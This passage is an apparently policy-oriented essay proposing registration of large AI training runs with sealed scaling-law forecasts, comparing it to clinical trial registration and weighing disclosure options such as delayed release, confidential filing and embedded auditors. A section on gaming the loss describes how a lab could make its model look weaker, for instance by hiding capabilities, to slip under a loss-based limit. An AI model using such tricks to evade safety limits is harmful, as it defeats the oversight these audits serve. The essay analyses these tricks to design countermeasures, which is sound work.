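Only the later trials were registered. Two other explanations did not fit. The share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and industry sponsorship made no difference to the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials did find a significant benefit on a heart disease outcome other than the main one. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterward, as many as 14 of the 25 (56 percent) might have reported success, almost exactly the earlier rate.

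Registration may not fully explain this striking result. Ordinary care for heart disease improved a great deal over those decades, which left new treatments less room to help. Since registration began for all the trials at about the same time, the study couldn't compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years.

Medical journals could insist on trial registration because researchers needed to publish, and drug companies needed the FDA's approval to sell anything. A frontier lab can sell a model without either. A trial's plan also reveals fairly little that competitors can use, because the drug is usually under patent, whereas a lab's training plan may be among its most valuable secrets. In one respect, registration should work better for AI. A trial typically tests only whether a drug beats the alternative, while a scaling law predicts a particular number, so it is much easier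 to show that the prediction was wrong.

### Are there enough runs?

Only a handful of labs would register runs of 10^26 FLOP, perhaps a few each per year, so the sample would be too small to estimate precisely how often such runs fail. If one of six runs failed, for example, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate would extend from 0.4 to 64 percent.

Testing a forecast takes far fewer runs than estimating a failure rate. If labs' error bands are well calibrated, each should contain the result 95 percent of the time. The chance that two or more of six independent runs would land outside their bands is about 3 percent, so two unexplained misses would cast serious doubt on either the bands or the scaling law behind them. The runs would not be fully independent, since every lab might run out of good text in the same year, but outsiders would want to know about a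 cluster of misses with that cause.

The capability forecasts are harder to test because their errors are larger and the successful forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues covered only a small increase in compute. It could take several years of registered runs to learn how wide the error band on a capability forecast should be. A registration threshold of 10^25 FLOP would speed this up by including many more runs.

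### How a lab could game the loss

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* how a company could train an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, so its loss on that token would be infinite, and so would its average loss.

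An infinite loss would fool nobody, but a smaller increase might. Suppose that one token in 200 contains a Z, and that the model gives each of them a probability of one in a million. Its surprise at those tokens would rise from a normal value of 2 to 13.8, raising the average loss by 11.8/200, or about 0.06. That would have raised the loss of the unreleased OpenAI model of November 2026 from 0.732 to 0.79, which is worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's.

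A proposal to limit AI development by loss would give a company a reason to want its model to look worse. Pachocki published OpenAI's curve partly to argue for the proposal. Under it, labs would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Two of them, in Lorica's summary, are that labs would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, despite its alignment problems, and that they could spend the wait finding better ways to train.

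Larsen and colleagues share the concern about waiting time. Unused improvements would pile up, and a lab could apply them all at once if it broke the limit or the limit expired. (gw's explanation of OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 describes a similar backlog that arose by accident.) Larsen and colleagues also think existing base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favor the proposal, preferably with an independent adjudicator and limits on new training methods, but they think there are better ways to slow down.

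A limit would also interrupt the experiment that this kind of disclosure is meant to allow, because the most useful runs for testing the weak claim are those that push loss lower than ever before. A lab that wants to impress investors has reason to make its loss look low, for example by letting test text into the training data, but a limit would give a lab close to it reason to make its loss look high. If the same number is used both to attract investors and to enforce the limit, an auditor has to check for both kinds of cheating.

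Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. That should work for the missing letter. They admit that other cases are unclear, such as when a company switches to predicting several tokens at once or adds data that happens to raise the loss. A sealed forecast is harder to game than a limit, because a lab that tampered with only the large run would miss its own forecast. To avoid that, it would have to tamper with all its small runs in the same way, and more people would have to know about it.

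A test set held by a third party solves a different problem, memorization. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily. Scoring 10 million tokens with a model of a trillion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or around $45 of chip time. Under the assumptions used earlier for OpenAI's small dataset, the random error would be only about 0.0006. Because the lab won't hand over its model and the third party shouldn't hand over its text, someone both trust would have to run the test on the lab's own computers and delete the text afterward.

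### What rivals would learn

Money is a minor obstacle. If the standard post-training used 1 percent of a run's compute, it would add a little over $2 million to a run of 10^26 FLOP, and that would probably be the largest direct expense unless something went wrong. The serious obstacle is that competitors would learn from the disclosures. A register entry would reveal when to expect a new model and how large it would be. A forecast's exponent would show how well a lab's methods scale, and the report of a failed run could save competitors from repeating it.

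Pachocki and McCandlish knowingly accepted some of this burden, which suggests that labs can bear it. But each company chose what to reveal and when, which is a much smaller burden than promising in advance to reveal whatever happens.

To test a lab's prediction, outsiders need to know only how much compute was used, the forecast and the result. The lab could keep its architecture, data sources and training methods secret forever. The small-run results in the sealed file are more sensitive because a competitor could study them for clues, so they might go only to an auditor.

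**Delayed release** would remove much of the remaining harm, because frontier training compute grows so quickly that a year-old figure usually describes a run well behind the current ones. The delay must be set before anyone knows the result. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on strategic papers let managers decide afterward what to publish, which brings back selection bias. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and published its loss in November 2026, nearly nine months later than a one-year rule would have required. But during that year, investors and governments would still be making decisions with no better information than they have now.

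**Confidential filing** is quicker, and the EU already has a channel for it. There is also a voluntary precedent, since METR based its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's expected capabilities and training. An evaluator like METR has to trust the company, whereas a regulator can punish false statements. But if nothing is made public, readers have to trust the regulator's account of scaling instead of the lab's. The regulator should at least publish annual totals, such as nine runs registered, six forecasts met, two missed and one run abandoned. Those totals would show outsiders the selection they now have to guess at. Quarterly totals would be riskier for the labs, because in some quarters only one company might have finished a run.

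Embedded auditors can see more than a regulator who reads documents. METR had this access for its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, on terms that others could copy. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could say that something had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers got METR's main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

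An auditor of scaling forecasts would have an easier job. Checking whether 1.411 lies between 1.378 and 1.418 takes no judgment, and the auditor could publish the answer without revealing any of the three numbers. Judging excuses, such as a bug blamed for a missed forecast, would be harder, and the auditor would depend on engineers who felt free to speak. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for a METR investigation, has probably made engineers less willing to talk.

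These measures work better together. A lab could publish the register entry and the hash before a run, let an auditor announce the verdict soon after it, and release the numbers a year later. The lab would give up some secrecy about the run's timing and size, and it could no longer keep quiet about a failure. Labs are unlikely to do this alone, because the first to do so would expose its failures while its rivals kept hiding theirs. A joint agreement or a law would remove this disadvantage, and the labs are already discussing shared measurements of loss for safety reasons. If they agree on a common dataset and an adjudicator for that purpose, adding a sealed forecast to each run would take very little extra work.
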